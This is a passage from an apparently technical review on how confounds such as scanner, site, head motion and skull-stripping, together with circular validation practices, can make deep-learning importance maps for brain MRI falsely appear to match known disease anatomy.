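Scanners differ in noise, blur and the contrast between tissues, and these differences can look like anatomical ones. Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*, cite a study in which changing between a GE and a Siemens scanner altered measured cortical thickness by 0.15 millimetres, when the cortex is about 2.5 millimetres thick. If a network used such a difference, the cortex could correctly receive high importance scores, and the map would look like a map of cortical thinning.

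The scanner is useful for diagnosis only if patients and controls are unevenly distributed across scanners. In ADNI they are. The supplement by Tinauer and colleagues lists the sites of the 3,269 scans from which they drew their matched sample. Overall, 32% of the scans came from patients, but the share varied enormously:

| ADNI site | Patients' scans | Controls' scans |
|---|---|---|
| 027 | 40 | 0 |
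| 005 | 31 | 3 |
| 130 | 83 | 24 |
| 073 | 11 | 122 |
| 002 | 8 | 84 |
| 041 | 0 | 80 |

These counts show how much a network could gain from the site alone. Suppose a rule labels every scan from a site as "patient" if the site has more than its share of patients, and as "control" otherwise. With patients and controls weighted equally, the rule is right about 70% of the time. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because the rule is tested on the same scans that define it, and many people contributed several scans. The same rule applied to manufacturers is right only about 55% of the time. All these scans came from 3-tesla machines, so field strength could not help here, but it could in a mixed sample.

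Pooling several studies can make the imbalance worse. In Hwang and colleagues' biomarker-based groups, 621 of the 718 people on the Alzheimer's side came from ADNI, compared with 250 of the 718 controls. Guessing the group from the study alone would be right 76% of the time, so their results depend on how well they removed the differences between studies.

Kushol and colleagues trained three types of network to identify the scanner manufacturer from T1-weighted scans, and accuracy exceeded 98% in both phases of ADNI that they tested. They had already stripped the skulls, corrected uneven brightness, aligned the scans and normalised their intensities, so this routine preprocessing evidently leaves traces of the manufacturer.

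### Testing whether a network uses the scanner

A network can rely on this kind of shortcut and still produce a convincing importance map. MIDAS's *Parkinson’s Classification and the Hidden Traps of Multi-Site Data*, a summary of a talk by the radiology researcher Matthias Wilms, describes a network that recognised Parkinson's disease with about 80% accuracy. Clinicians saw that its importance maps matched the known pathology and said, "We trust this system." Wilms's team then held back one site from training, and accuracy on that site dropped. The summary doesn't give the size of the drop, and differences between the patients at that site and those at the other sites could explain some of it.

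In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson’s disease classification*, Souza, Winder, Wilms and colleagues used 1,880 scans from 41 sites and 19 scanner models. Their network distinguished people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people with 74% accuracy. They then replaced the network's last layer with a new linear one and trained only the new layer on other prediction tasks. Using only features the network had already learned for diagnosis, the new layer predicted the scanner model with 79% accuracy, the site with 71% and the person's sex with 75%.

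These figures show that the network's features contain this information, but not that the diagnosis depends on it. For example, Parkinson's disease was about equally common in the men and women of this dataset, so sex could not help with the diagnosis, yet the features still contained it. (Always guessing "male" would have been right for 65% of the test set.) Features from an untrained network might also reveal the scanner, and testing them as a null comparison would show how much of the information comes from training on Parkinson's disease.

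Souza and colleagues tried to test whether the network uses the site and scanner information present in its features. They used mediation analysis, which splits the association between the true and the predicted diagnosis into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through a third variable. For site, the indirect part was as large as the direct part (1.50 and 1.49). For scanner, the indirect part was about a quarter of the total. But the third variable was the site or scanner predicted from the network's own features. One of the sources contributed only healthy people, so features that detect Parkinson's disease also help predict whether a scan came from there. Some real disease information could therefore count as a site effect. Predicting the site among healthy people only would avoid this.

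Measuring the network's performance within each site is simpler. If a site has one scanner and one protocol, neither can help the network distinguish patients from controls at that site. A network that does well on the pooled data but poorly within sites has probably learned to recognize each site and predict from its share of patients.

Leave-one-site-out evaluation goes further by excluding each site from training in turn and testing the network on it. *BRIEF* (2025) used this design for schizophrenia, where a standard method, the random forest, reached 71.4% accuracy on functional connectivity. The network cannot have learned the proportion of patients at the test site, but it can still use a cue that works the same way at every site, such as age or, in functional MRI, head motion. Poor accuracy at a new site could mean that its patients have milder illness or only that its images are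 unfamiliar. Kushol and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially when they trained networks on one manufacturer's scans and tested them on another's, and unfamiliar images alone could cause that.

Some models do transfer well. *LoV3D* (2026) tested a model developed on ADNI, without any adjustment, on two outside datasets. The model reached 95.4% accuracy on 523 scans from a single London scanner, and 82.9% on 989 Australian scans in the harder task of distinguishing healthy people, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. The paper concludes that the model learned anatomy that does not depend on the scanner. The London result is good evidence that the model can work without relying on differences between scanners, since all the scans came from one machine. However, the model apparently also receives some clinical information, so some of its accuracy may not come from the images.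 Neither dataset can rule out that the anatomy it learned is general atrophy.

### Harmonisation

Harmonisation tries to remove scanner effects from the data. The most popular method, ComBat, was originally a tool for gene-expression data. It models a measurement y, such as the volume of one region, for a person scanned at site s as

y = α + βx + γₛ + δₛe,

where α is the overall average, x holds the characteristics whose effects should survive (such as age, sex and diagnosis), γₛ is the site's shift, δₛ is its scale and e is the person's remaining deviation. ComBat estimates these quantities, steadies the site estimates by pooling information across many regions, and returns α + βx + e.

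The choice of covariates x matters a great deal when patients are unevenly distributed across sites. Suppose two sites have identical scanners, but patients make up 80% of the people at one and 20% at the other. Hippocampal volume averages 2.84 cm³ in patients and 3.54 cm³ in controls, so the site averages are 2.98 and 3.40 cm³ solely because the proportions of patients differ. If x omits diagnosis, harmonisation treats the difference between sites as a scanner effect and removes it. This shrinks the average difference between patients and controls from 0.70 to 0.45 cm³, removing more than a third of the disease effect.

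Including the diagnosis in x prevents this loss, but harmonising a new patient's scan would then require the diagnosis that the network is supposed to predict. Harmonising the whole dataset before splitting it also lets test diagnoses influence the data. *Harmonization for Parkinson’s Disease Multi-Dataset T1 MRI Morphometry Classification* warns of circular reasoning in removing site effects and notes a newer method that builds ComBat into the training pipeline to avoid leakage. Hwang and colleagues learned the effects of age and sex from healthy people only, and harmonised the training data before bringing in the test data.

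Estimating site effects from healthy people alone would also preserve disease effects, but it requires healthy people at every site. Four of the ADNI sites that Tinauer and colleagues list contributed only patients' scans. At such a site, no statistical method can separate a scanner effect from a disease effect without further data or assumptions. *PANDA* (2026) makes the same general objection to ComBat, which assumes that the two effects are separable.

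ComBat has succeeded mostly with regional measurements. When Kushol and colleagues applied ComBat-based methods to whole images, disease classification did not noticeably improve. One likely reason is that ComBat adjusts the average and spread of each value separately, while a network can recognise a scanner from the texture formed by neighbouring voxels.

Another approach changes the network instead of the images. The review *Deep learning in neuroimaging data analysis* describes a method by Dinsdale and colleagues that trains one part of the network to extract features and perform the main task, and another to identify the scanner from those features. The features are then adjusted so that the second part can no longer identify the scanner. Souza and colleagues point out that this method needs both patients and healthy people from every scanner, or at least healthy people from every scanner.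 Otherwise, removing information about the scanner can also remove information about the disease.

*PANDA* proposes to avoid scanner labels by training the MRI features to agree with measurements that do not depend on the MRI scanner, such as cognitive scores or PET. This should discourage the network from encoding scanner noise. But cognitive scores depend on the diagnosis, so a site with mostly patients has low scores, and a network could match them partly by recognising the site.

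### When removing a confound adds information

The simplest correction is to predict each input from the confound with a linear regression and subtract the prediction. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed in *Confound-leakage* that this can add information about the confound to the inputs.

Suppose an input can only be 0 or 1. It equals 1 in 50% of people without depression and 52% of people with it, so it is almost useless for recognising depression. Regressing out depression subtracts 0.50 from the input for everyone in the first group and 0.52 for everyone in the second. The corrected values are −0.50 and 0.50 for people without depression, and −0.52 and 0.48 for people with it. Both groups now average zero, so a linear model can't use the input to separate them. A decision tree can separate them perfectly, because the groups have no values in common. If depression is related to the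 diagnosis, the tree can now use depression to help predict the diagnosis, even though the regression was meant to prevent this.

Continuous inputs can also leak if their distributions are skewed or have several peaks. Subtracting the average then shifts differently shaped distributions relative to each other, and a nonlinear model can use the shapes. The effect grows with the number of inputs.

Hamdan and colleagues showed that correcting for confounds can leak information into the corrected data. They used 6,016 speech measurements from 126 people, some of whom had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The area under the curve was 0.71 without correction, 0.86 after correction for age, sex, education and depression, and 0.91 after correction for depression alone. When they shuffled each speech measurement among the participants before the correction, which destroyed any real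 relationship with ADHD, the area was still 0.84. Estimating the correction from healthy people only, as researchers often do for age in dementia, didn't prevent the leak.

The correction replaced all ten of the most important inputs. A researcher who explained the corrected model would have reported a new set of markers for ADHD, and could have cited the correction as evidence that these markers did not reflect depression.

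Better performance after a correction is therefore a warning sign of a leak but not proof, since removing noise can also reveal a real signal. In 2025, *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reported that predictions of scores on a standard cognitive test improved slightly after the removal of age, sex and education, and attributed the improvement to leakage. The shuffling test helps to tell the two explanations apart, because shuffled inputs contain no signal to reveal. Hamdan and colleagues caution that the test can miss some leaks, and they know of no procedure that definitely rules them out.

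Their experiments did not include brain images, but the same conditions of many inputs, skewed values and a nonlinear network are common in imaging. Dyrba and colleagues' voxel-by-voxel correction was used under these conditions. Age is unlikely to have leaked much there, because the groups' average ages were almost equal, but the shuffling test could easily check the other variables they removed.

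### Head motion

In functional MRI, head movement typically makes distant brain regions look less strongly connected than they are, and neighbouring regions more strongly connected. Autistic participants tend to move more in the scanner than controls, and according to a long-standing theory, autism itself weakens long-distance connections. The importance scores of a network that detected movement could therefore agree with the autism literature, some of which may contain the same artefact.

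Vidya and colleagues excluded the people who moved most, but that doesn't make the remaining groups equal. Kassraian-Fard and colleagues also matched the groups on average head movement, age and IQ, and took the same number of autistic people and controls from every site. This left only 154 people, 77 in each group. Researchers with larger samples can test whether the network's output predicts head movement among controls, where autism can't explain the relationship.

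### Skull-stripping

Software that treats every scan the same way can also introduce a confound. Tinauer and colleagues' experiment with skull-stripping is the most detailed recent example. They used 990 ADNI scans per group, matched the groups on age and sex, and kept all of each person's scans in the same part of the data. They aligned the scans to a template by stretching each brain locally to fit.

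They then prepared the scans in eight ways, four with the skull and four without. Each set of four had one ordinary scan and three in pure black and white, where a voxel was white if its brightness exceeded 13.75%, 27.5% or 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. With the skull removed, the lowest threshold leaves little more than a silhouette of the brain. Higher thresholds also reveal the ventricles and then some of the hippocampus.

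For each version, the researchers trained a small convolutional network up to 30 times, with ten ways of splitting the data and three sets of starting weights. They also tested the networks on local scans from Graz, Austria, 401 from healthy people and 358 from patients. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Images | ADNI, with skull | ADNI, skull-stripped | Graz, with skull | Graz, skull-stripped |
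|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scan | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| Black and white, 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| Black and white, 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% | 69.5% | about 68% |

On ADNI data, networks did almost as well with near-silhouettes of the brain as with full scans. This is one reason Tinauer and colleagues regard the contour left by skull-stripping as a shortcut.

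The Graz results are the best evidence for this reading. Skull-stripping raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points on ADNI, but on the local scans the advantage almost disappeared, and networks trained on near-silhouettes fell close to chance. An outline that simply measured atrophy should have transferred better. Skull-stripping, but not alignment alone, also shifted the number of brain voxels between ADNI and the local scans.

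This shift also makes the failure harder to interpret. If every local brain measures slightly larger or smaller, a network's cut-off between patient and control is in the wrong place, even if the network still ranks people correctly by atrophy. The area under the curve would normally show whether the ranking is correct, because it does not depend on a cut-off. But the published areas match the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the researchers apparently calculated them from yes-or-no predictions made at that cut-off. The local patients and controls also came from two different studies, so differences between them could have affected the result.

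One objection to the shortcut reading is that atrophy itself changes the brain's outline. Tinauer and colleagues acknowledge that flexible alignment removes much of this effect but not all. Their results also show that a network can do well without the artificial contour. With the skull still present, the network reached 78.0% accuracy on black-and-white images at the highest threshold, compared with 71.1% on ordinary scans. Removing information raised accuracy, probably because a small network learns more easily from images without irrelevant variation in brightness. Skull-stripping may help partly for the same reason.

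Some of the disagreement is about what a network should use. Loss of volume is an established marker of Alzheimer's disease, and a doctor may be content with a network that measures it, but Tinauer and colleagues treat reliance on volume as a bias and contrast it with "biologically specific microstructural changes". The brain's outline is a problem mainly because it is unspecific and sensitive to the preprocessing software, which makes it a poor basis for claiming that a network has found Alzheimer's disease in the hippocampus.

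The importance maps, which have high scores at the edge of the brain, are weaker evidence than the comparison of accuracies, which doesn't depend on any explanation method. The map for full skull-stripped scans correlated at 0.58 with the map for the near-silhouettes. But both maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation with β = 0. This kind of rule favoured sharp boundaries in Siegel and colleagues' tests, and skull-stripping creates a very sharp boundary.

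The accuracies show that the outline is *sufficient* for good performance on ADNI, but a network trained on full scans might still rely on the hippocampus. A direct test would change only the outline in the scans given to that network, for example by shaving a thin layer off the edge of every brain or by using different skull-stripping software. If its predictions changed substantially while the hippocampus and ventricles stayed the same, the network would be relying on the outline.

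## How validation becomes circular

Confounds distort what a network learns, but a comparison with known biology can mislead even without them. The validation is circular if researchers chose, built or judged the importance map using the same knowledge they then tested it against, because those choices made agreement largely certain in advance. This rarely involves dishonesty, and each choice can look sensible on its own.

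### Selecting and testing on the same data

The best-known kind of circularity is double dipping, in which researchers use a dataset to decide what to test, then run the test on the same data. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues described it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives the example of an experiment that does not change the average firing rate of a group of neurons. The researchers then split the neurons by their initial activity and find that the two halves changed differently. But some neurons were quiet at the start only by chance, and these tend to fire more at the second measurement even if the experiment has no effect.

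Suppose 50 patients and 50 controls do not truly differ in any of 100 independent brain regions. The region with the largest apparent shrinkage will still be about 0.5 standard deviations smaller in the patients, and an ordinary test on the same people will give a p-value of about 0.01. Testing that region in a new group of people solves this problem because the noise in the two samples is unrelated, so the expected difference is zero.

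### Existing knowledge presented as a discovery

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes another kind of circularity, which new data can't remove. The argument distinguishes three types of model:

- A benchmark model contains all the important existing knowledge about a phenomenon and nothing else.
- A speculative model contains a new feature that may or may not matter.
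- A strawman model is a weak null model that leaves out the existing knowledge that would explain the new feature.

An analysis is circular if it accepts a model because of a test that the model was almost certain to pass. In a circular analysis of knowledge, a new feature follows from facts that researchers already know, but they test it against a strawman model that leaves out those facts. The feature passes, and the same aspect of the data now has two explanations, the old one and a redundant new one.

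Rubinov demonstrates this with an artificial brain network and a made-up feature, a "controllable core" of regions that a little stimulation can activate. The core's strength in this network was 3.02. The median was 2.72 in random networks that kept only each region's number of connections (p < 0.01), so the core looked like a discovery. But the median rose to 3.00 when the random networks also kept the known clusters of regions, and the core was no longer significantly stronger than expected (p = 0.36).

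To estimate how common the problem is, Rubinov searched ten leading journals for articles on brain networks from 2014 to 2018 and judged the 235 results by hand. Of these, 61% contained a relevant model, and 56% of those had at least one circular analysis of knowledge (95% interval 48% to 64%). A wider search of all journals from 2013 to 2022 found 11,395 articles. Multiplying this by 0.61 and 0.56 gives about 3,900 affected studies. Rubinov cautiously reports more than three thousand. The estimate assumes that *Nature*, *Neuron* and the other eight journals are typical of the field. Rubinov did not assess how many of the studies' main conclusions depended on the circular part.

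The proposed remedy is to test new features against benchmark models. Researchers generate many datasets that match everything already known and are otherwise random, calculate the new feature in each, and check whether its value in the real data is unusual by comparison. But some disorders, such as schizophrenia, are too varied to specify a benchmark for. Rubinov accepts this and suggests starting with narrower, better-defined parts of the disorder.

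Researchers who validate importance maps usually hope the maps will match what is already known. The hippocampus shrinks in every Alzheimer's cohort, so a map that marks it for the wrong reason will match the literature in the next cohort too. Replication will then make the match look more convincing. The untrained network whose map correlated at 0.40 with a dementia meta-analysis would probably produce a similar correlation on new scans.

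A benchmark model is most useful for testing claims that a network has found a new marker. Researchers could create artificial patients and controls who differ only in known ways, such as hippocampal and ventricular volume, and train the same type of network on them. If a region scores highly in the real data but not in the artificial data, known atrophy does not explain its score. High scores in both datasets provide no new information about the disease.

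### Choosing the map that looks right

Researchers have to choose an explanation method, its settings, a threshold and one of several trained networks. If they look at the maps first, they will prefer a map with a bright hippocampus and see a noisy one as a sign that something went wrong.

Suppose a team has five trained networks, four explanation methods and two thresholds, which gives 40 maps. The maps' agreement with the reference averages 0.40 and varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the maps vary independently, the best of the 40 will reach about 0.51 on average, even though no combination is really better than another. Readers can't correct for a search like this unless the paper reports it, as Wang and colleagues did for their search over 850 combinations of smoothing and threshold.

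Choosing the method on one half of the patients and reporting its score on the other half would remove the part of its advantage that comes from noise in the sample. A bias in the method, such as a tendency to highlight edges, would still raise its agreement with the reference in both halves.

Researchers therefore have to base the choice on something other than the disease, such as a ground-truth test, a masking test or weight randomisation. In *AdaptAD*, the maps before and after randomisation correlated at only 0.22, which can be calculated without knowing which brain regions Alzheimer's disease affects. *AdaptAD* also displays its maps after 10 millimetres of smoothing but calculates their enrichment in expected regions without smoothing, so choosing a smoothing level for its appearance could not improve the enrichment result.

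### A reference from the same scans

Researchers sometimes run a conventional analysis on the scans that trained the network and use the result as the reference. *Explainable concept mappings of MRI* (Tinauer, Damulina and colleagues, 2024) did this with maps of R2*, a measure of how fast the MRI signal fades. In grey matter, R2* rises with the amount of iron. Earlier studies had found that people with Alzheimer's disease had extra iron in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

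The researchers used 226 scans from 117 patients at their outpatient clinic and 226 scans from 219 controls in a community study. The network reached an average balanced accuracy of 75.6%. They explained the network with concept relevance propagation, which produces a separate map for each channel of a hidden layer instead of the single map produced by ordinary relevance propagation. Each map includes only the relevance that passes through its channel, and each channel responds to a different learned pattern, or concept. In the maps for the four most important concepts, relevance was high in and around the basal ganglia and differed between patients and controls.

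Tinauer and colleagues then compared the R2* values of the two groups region by region. Patients had a higher median in the basal ganglia on both sides, for example 30.8 against 29.0 per second on the left. They present the agreement between the two analyses as support for using such maps to validate networks and to find diseased tissue.

But both analyses used the same images and diagnoses. If these patients had more iron than other patients by chance, or moved more in the scanner in a way that changed their R2* values, the network and the regional comparison would both detect the difference. Their agreement shows that the network probably relied on something a simple analysis can also detect, but it is not a second piece of evidence that the disease causes the difference.

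The agreement is also weaker than it first appears. In the left pallidum, part of the basal ganglia, relevance differed significantly between the groups in all four concepts, but R2* was nearly identical (36.5 in controls and 36.4 in patients). Relevance in the left basal ganglia as a whole was lower in patients for three concepts and higher for one, so it is unclear which result would have counted as disagreement. The thalamus, where R2* was the same in both groups, would have been a good control region, but the published relevance figures cover only the basal ganglia.

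The researchers also cite post-mortem studies of iron, which are a better reference because they come from different people and a different kind of measurement. However, the team chose R2* partly because of these studies. Wang and colleagues took a similar precaution by excluding ADNI studies from the meta-analysis they used to judge an ADNI network.

### A diagnosis that already contains the reference

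Validation can be circular even when the reference comes from other people, if doctors made the diagnoses using the same criterion as the reference. Tam, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Quantitative Approach for Evaluating Disease Focus and Interpretability*, note that doctors often use atrophy on MRI to diagnose and assess Alzheimer's disease. A network trained on such diagnoses may learn the doctors' rule, and its importance map would then show the hippocampus because the doctors had looked for atrophy there.

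A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose memory and hippocampal volume are unrelated in a group of people, and the disease has no effect on the hippocampus. A doctor gives equal weight to poor memory and a small hippocampus, and diagnoses the half of the group with the worse total. The diagnosed people's hippocampi will be on average 1.1 standard deviations smaller than everyone else's. A network could learn this difference, a faithful method could correctly highlight the hippocampus, and the resulting map would match textbook descriptions of the disease.

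The hippocampus does shrink in Alzheimer's disease, so the shared criterion exaggerates a real effect. The concern is greater for memory-clinic data than for ADNI, which bases its diagnostic groups mainly on memory tests and clinical ratings. Biomarkers can cause the same problem. Hwang and colleagues required abnormal tau for some people in their biomarker-based groups, so checking a network trained on those groups against tau staging would be partly circular.

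To avoid circularity, researchers need a diagnosis and a reference based on different evidence. They could define patients by amyloid in spinal fluid and check the importance map against atrophy in another cohort, or use autopsy diagnoses from pathologists who had not seen the scans.

### Importance that the design put there

If a network is given only scans of the temporal lobes, its importance map can't highlight any other region. Researchers usually notice this constraint, but they may overlook subtler ones in how they build the network or draw the map.

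*Parcel2Progression* (2026) divides the brain into atlas regions and calculates a single importance score for each. It concludes from high scores in the hippocampus, amygdala and neighbouring regions that the model's decisions follow "anatomically plausible and disease-consistent patterns". Other regions could have scored highest, so the ranking is informative. But the three-dimensional maps were made by colouring the regions of a standard atlas according to their average scores, so the neat anatomical outlines come from the atlas. A map would look the same if the network had used only a few voxels at the edge of a region.

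Training can also reward a network for putting its importance in the right place. The R2* study by Tinauer and colleagues added such a reward to the usual training objective:

total loss = classification loss − Σ RᵢMᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the relevance of voxel i, and Mᵢ is 1 inside the brain and 0 outside. Because the total relevance is fixed, raising it inside the brain lowers it outside. The researchers also kept only models with at least 95% of their relevance inside the brain. This is a mild constraint that does not favour the basal ganglia over other regions, but it does mean that the absence of importance outside the brain is no longer a finding. With a mask of the hippocampus, high importance in the hippocampus would not be one either.

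Researchers who use such rewards hope that improving a network's explanations will also improve how it makes decisions. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this assumption, which underlies a family of methods called explanation-guided learning, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to recognise the clothing. They also added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background matched to each type of clothing, or a colour cast over the whole image. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the correct answer 95% of the time.

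The researchers compared two ways of giving the network the clothing's location. Some training objectives penalised importance outside the clothing or pushed the importance map towards the clothing's outline. Others changed the training images. The most successful of these, called Sufficiency, also trained the network on images that showed only the clothing.

Objectives that acted on the map raised the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcut no longer matched the answer. Objectives that changed the images improved that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility.

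Dembinsky and colleagues also measured faithfulness by altering the highest-scoring parts of each image first and recording how soon and how strongly the output changed. The results were mixed. When they combined all the objectives on images with the coloured square, the network became more accurate without the shortcut, relied more on the clothing and produced more plausible maps, but the maps became less faithful. The original maps were faithful partly because they marked the coloured square. The researchers suggest that training had shifted the importance scores towards the clothing more than it had shifted the network's actual reliance.

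They relate this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people optimise it directly. The improvement in plausibility also carried over mainly to gradient-based explanation methods, the kind that training had rewarded, and less to methods that hide or alter parts of the image. Researchers who use explanation-guided learning could check their network with a different kind of method from the one used in training. A large gap in plausibility between the two would suggest that training had mostly changed the appearance of the maps.

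These were small artificial images, so the exact figures are a poor guide to brain scans, but the three shortcuts do suggest where such training might fail. Showing the clothing alone removed the coloured square and many of the backgrounds, but not the colour cast, which also covered the clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the colour cast to imitate differences between scanners or sites. A scanner's blur or contrast affects the hippocampus as much as the rest of the image, so a network trained to concentrate on the hippocampus could still use blur or contrast as a shortcut.

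If the extra training helps a network work in new hospitals, that is still a good reason to use explanation-guided learning. But the map can't serve as independent evidence of the improvement.

### Searching the literature afterwards

Researchers often calculate the map, list the top regions and then look for publications that link each one to the disease. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* cites 21 examples of neuroimaging studies that support their explanations mainly with intuition, hypotheses and previous findings, and calls this approach prone to bias.

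*Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability* (2026) applied one method to several diseases and matched the highlighted regions to earlier work each time. The model highlighted the hippocampus, amygdala and prefrontal regions in schizophrenia and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and the paper cites the same source for both. On ADNI scans, the highlighted regions included the amygdala, the lateral ventricle, the medial superior frontal gyrus and the precentral gyrus, which the paper calls "well-established regions of early cognitive impairment".

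The importance of the amygdala and ventricle is easy to defend, but the precentral gyrus is among the last regions that tau reaches. That region might still be useful to a classifier, since *preserved* cortex there was a sign of high tau in Pulze and colleagues' models. A citation that reports damage there would then support the region's importance but give the wrong explanation for it.

The paper also masked the top regions and found that the predicted probability of disease fell faster. This is better evidence than any citation that the network uses those regions, because the test could have shown no faster fall.

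A literature search, however, seldom fails to find support. If nine out of ten regions have a supporting paper, all five regions in a random list will have one 59% of the time. That share rises if the researchers discuss only the regions for which they found support.

Writing down the expected regions in advance prevents this, especially if the list also names regions that would count against the network. If the map already exists, researchers can still run a blinded search. One researcher mixes the top regions with the same number of randomly drawn ones, and a colleague who hasn't seen the map searches for evidence on all of them with equal effort. If the random regions get nearly as much support, researchers can't use the literature to tell a good map from a bad one.

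### Scores that reward agreement

Some researchers rate the quality of a map or a network with a single number that measures its agreement with known atrophy. This makes comparisons repeatable, but it also defines quality as agreement with the expected answer.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Evaluation of the Saliency Map for Alzheimer's Disease Classifier*, proposed the volume change score. They divide each patient's brain into 95 regions and calculate two values for each region: the importance Sₙ, corrected for the region's size, and the change in volume ΔVₙ between the first and last visits. The score is the correlation between the two across regions, averaged over all I patients:

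VCS = (1/I) Σᵢ corr(Sₙ,ᵢ, ΔVₙ,ᵢ).

This method has the advantage of comparing each map with changes in the same person instead of with a typical patient. But a network that diagnosed everyone correctly from the hippocampus alone would score poorly if its maps accurately showed this, because the rest of the brain shrinks too. The formula also treats growth and shrinkage as opposites, so unless the researchers used absolute values, a network can't get full credit for using both a growing ventricle and a shrinking temporal lobe.

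Zhang and colleagues compared three networks. The first was an ordinary network, and the second was trained on slightly altered scans designed to mislead it. The third was trained the same way as the second, but the researchers also hid blocks of the scan, often those the network was using most. The networks scored 0.32, 0.51 and 0.60 respectively, and the researchers conclude that networks with higher scores tend to show more detail relevant to the disease. Since the score measures the match with atrophy, that conclusion nearly restates the score's definition. Hiding the most useful blocks also forces a network to use more of the brain, which raises the score.

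Accuracy independently supports the idea that the modified networks were better. It rose from 85.7% to 88.2% and then 90.2% on ADNI, and the third network also did best on three outside datasets. This doesn't show that the score is a good guide to accuracy, because two unrelated rankings of three networks would match one time in six.

Tam and colleagues base their disease-focus score directly on the literature. A region gets 2 points if it is among the most important in Alzheimer's disease, 1 if it changes but is less important, and 0 if the disease does not affect it. A network's score is the average over its ten highest-ranking regions. An ordinary network scored 1.75, while one first trained on other kinds of medical scans scored 1.9, with or without extra variation in its training images.

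The 1-point category gives four examples: the supramarginal cortex, the precentral cortex, the pallidum and the pars opercularis (part of the frontal lobe). These are the only regions outside the core group that appeared in the networks' top tens. They may come from a longer list, and the paper cites publications for them. But if the researchers defined the category after seeing the results, no region in the top tens was likely to score 0.

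A more practical problem is that the score failed to detect a suspicious importance map. Tam and colleagues point out that the pretrained network, when trained without extra variation in the images, gave a lot of importance to the empty background outside the brain. Adding the variation largely removed this, yet both versions scored 1.9 because the score ranks only regions of the brain.

The researchers also gave classifiers that used regional volumes a perfect disease-focus score of 2.0, and suggest that this helps explain their high accuracy. They based the score on how closely each measurement was related to the diagnosis in the data, so it doesn't depend on what the classifiers learned. It also counts some structures twice, since the top ten measurements included both the volume and the voxel count of the left hippocampus. On ADNI, three of the four volume-based classifiers had a larger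 area under the curve than the best network (0.97 or 0.98 against 0.94). On Australian scans, all four had a smaller area than that network (0.88 to 0.91 against 0.93), despite their higher disease-focus score.

### Robustness as a substitute for a reference

A metric can also become circular when researchers validate it by its agreement with clinical evidence, even if its formula doesn't include the disease. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) examined seven metrics on eight explanation methods, using structural MRI from the UK Biobank and ADNI, two prediction tasks and several types of network. It compared each metric with clinical evidence from voxel-based morphometry, associations with regional volumes, and expert radiologists' judgements.

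Many of the usual metrics had almost no relationship with this evidence and often depended more on the type of network than on the explanation method. Only the robustness score did well throughout. It measures how similar the maps stay when researchers retrain the network from different random starting points. The paper recommends it as a substitute for clinical validity.

Robustness is worth measuring because it exposes markers that depend on chance, and researchers with several trained networks can calculate it for any disease, including those with no agreed reference map. Of the 75 studies that Munroe and colleagues reviewed, 62 did not evaluate the robustness of their explanations. In one that did, maps from networks trained on ADNI and on a similar local dataset correlated at 0.59.

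The comparison does not establish that robust explanations are valid. Robustness ranked best because it tracked morphometry, regional volumes and radiologists' opinions, which are measures of plausibility. If the networks relied partly on something other than visible atrophy, the most faithful explanation methods would have matched morphometry less well, so even a perfect measure of faithfulness, which would rank those methods first, could have done worse than robustness.

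Noise alone can produce some of the relationship between robustness and agreement. Suppose each map is the sum of a stable pattern, which returns in every training run, and random noise. If maps from two runs correlate at r, and the stable pattern correlates with the reference at c, a single map correlates with the reference at

c√r.

Suppose method A has r = 0.3 and c = 0.6, while method B has r = 0.9 and c = 0.5. Single maps from A correlate with the reference at 0.33 and those from B at 0.47. B is more robust, so its single maps agree better with the reference even though its stable pattern matches less well. Averaging A's maps over many runs would reverse the order. The formula also doesn't show where the stable pattern comes from. It could reflect how the network reaches its output, the anatomy of the scans or the explanation method's tendency to highlight sharp edges.

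An explanation can therefore be stable and wrong. A program that ignored the network and always returned the same drawing of Alzheimer's atrophy would be perfectly robust, and its drawing would also agree with morphometry and win radiologists' approval. Real methods can come close to this, as with the stable but contradictory maps in Siegel and colleagues' multiple sclerosis comparison. A faithful method can also score poorly on robustness if the retrained networks rely on different regions.

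Researchers could learn more by validating the robustness score on tasks where they know which region carries the signal, such as Siegel and colleagues' corrected measurements. If the more robust methods also located the signal better, that would support the score without relying on expectations about the disease. Until then, it is safer to report robustness and plausibility side by side. *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (2026) does this for conventional measurements of volume and cortical thickness. It tests whether a finding survives a change of atlas or type of measurement, and separately assesses whether it makes anatomical sense.

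### Warning signs and remedies

| How the circle forms | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers choose a method, threshold or network by its map | The paper shows one map and gives no reason for its settings | Choose with a test that ignores the disease, and put null maps through the same choice |
| The reference comes from the same scans | The same cohort supplies the network's training data and the reference | Use other people and, if possible, another kind of measurement |
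| Diagnosis and reference share a criterion | Doctors saw the MRI, or the same biomarker defines both | Base the diagnosis on evidence that the reference does not contain |
| The design favours expected regions | The input omits most of the brain, or the training objective includes a mask | Test the network's behaviour on altered scans and at new sites |
| The literature search follows the result | Every top region has a supporting citation | List expected and unexpected regions in advance, or run a blinded search |
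| The metric rewards agreement | Researchers defined or validated the metric with atrophy or expert opinion | Validate the metric on tasks with a known signal |

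## What agreement and disagreement can show

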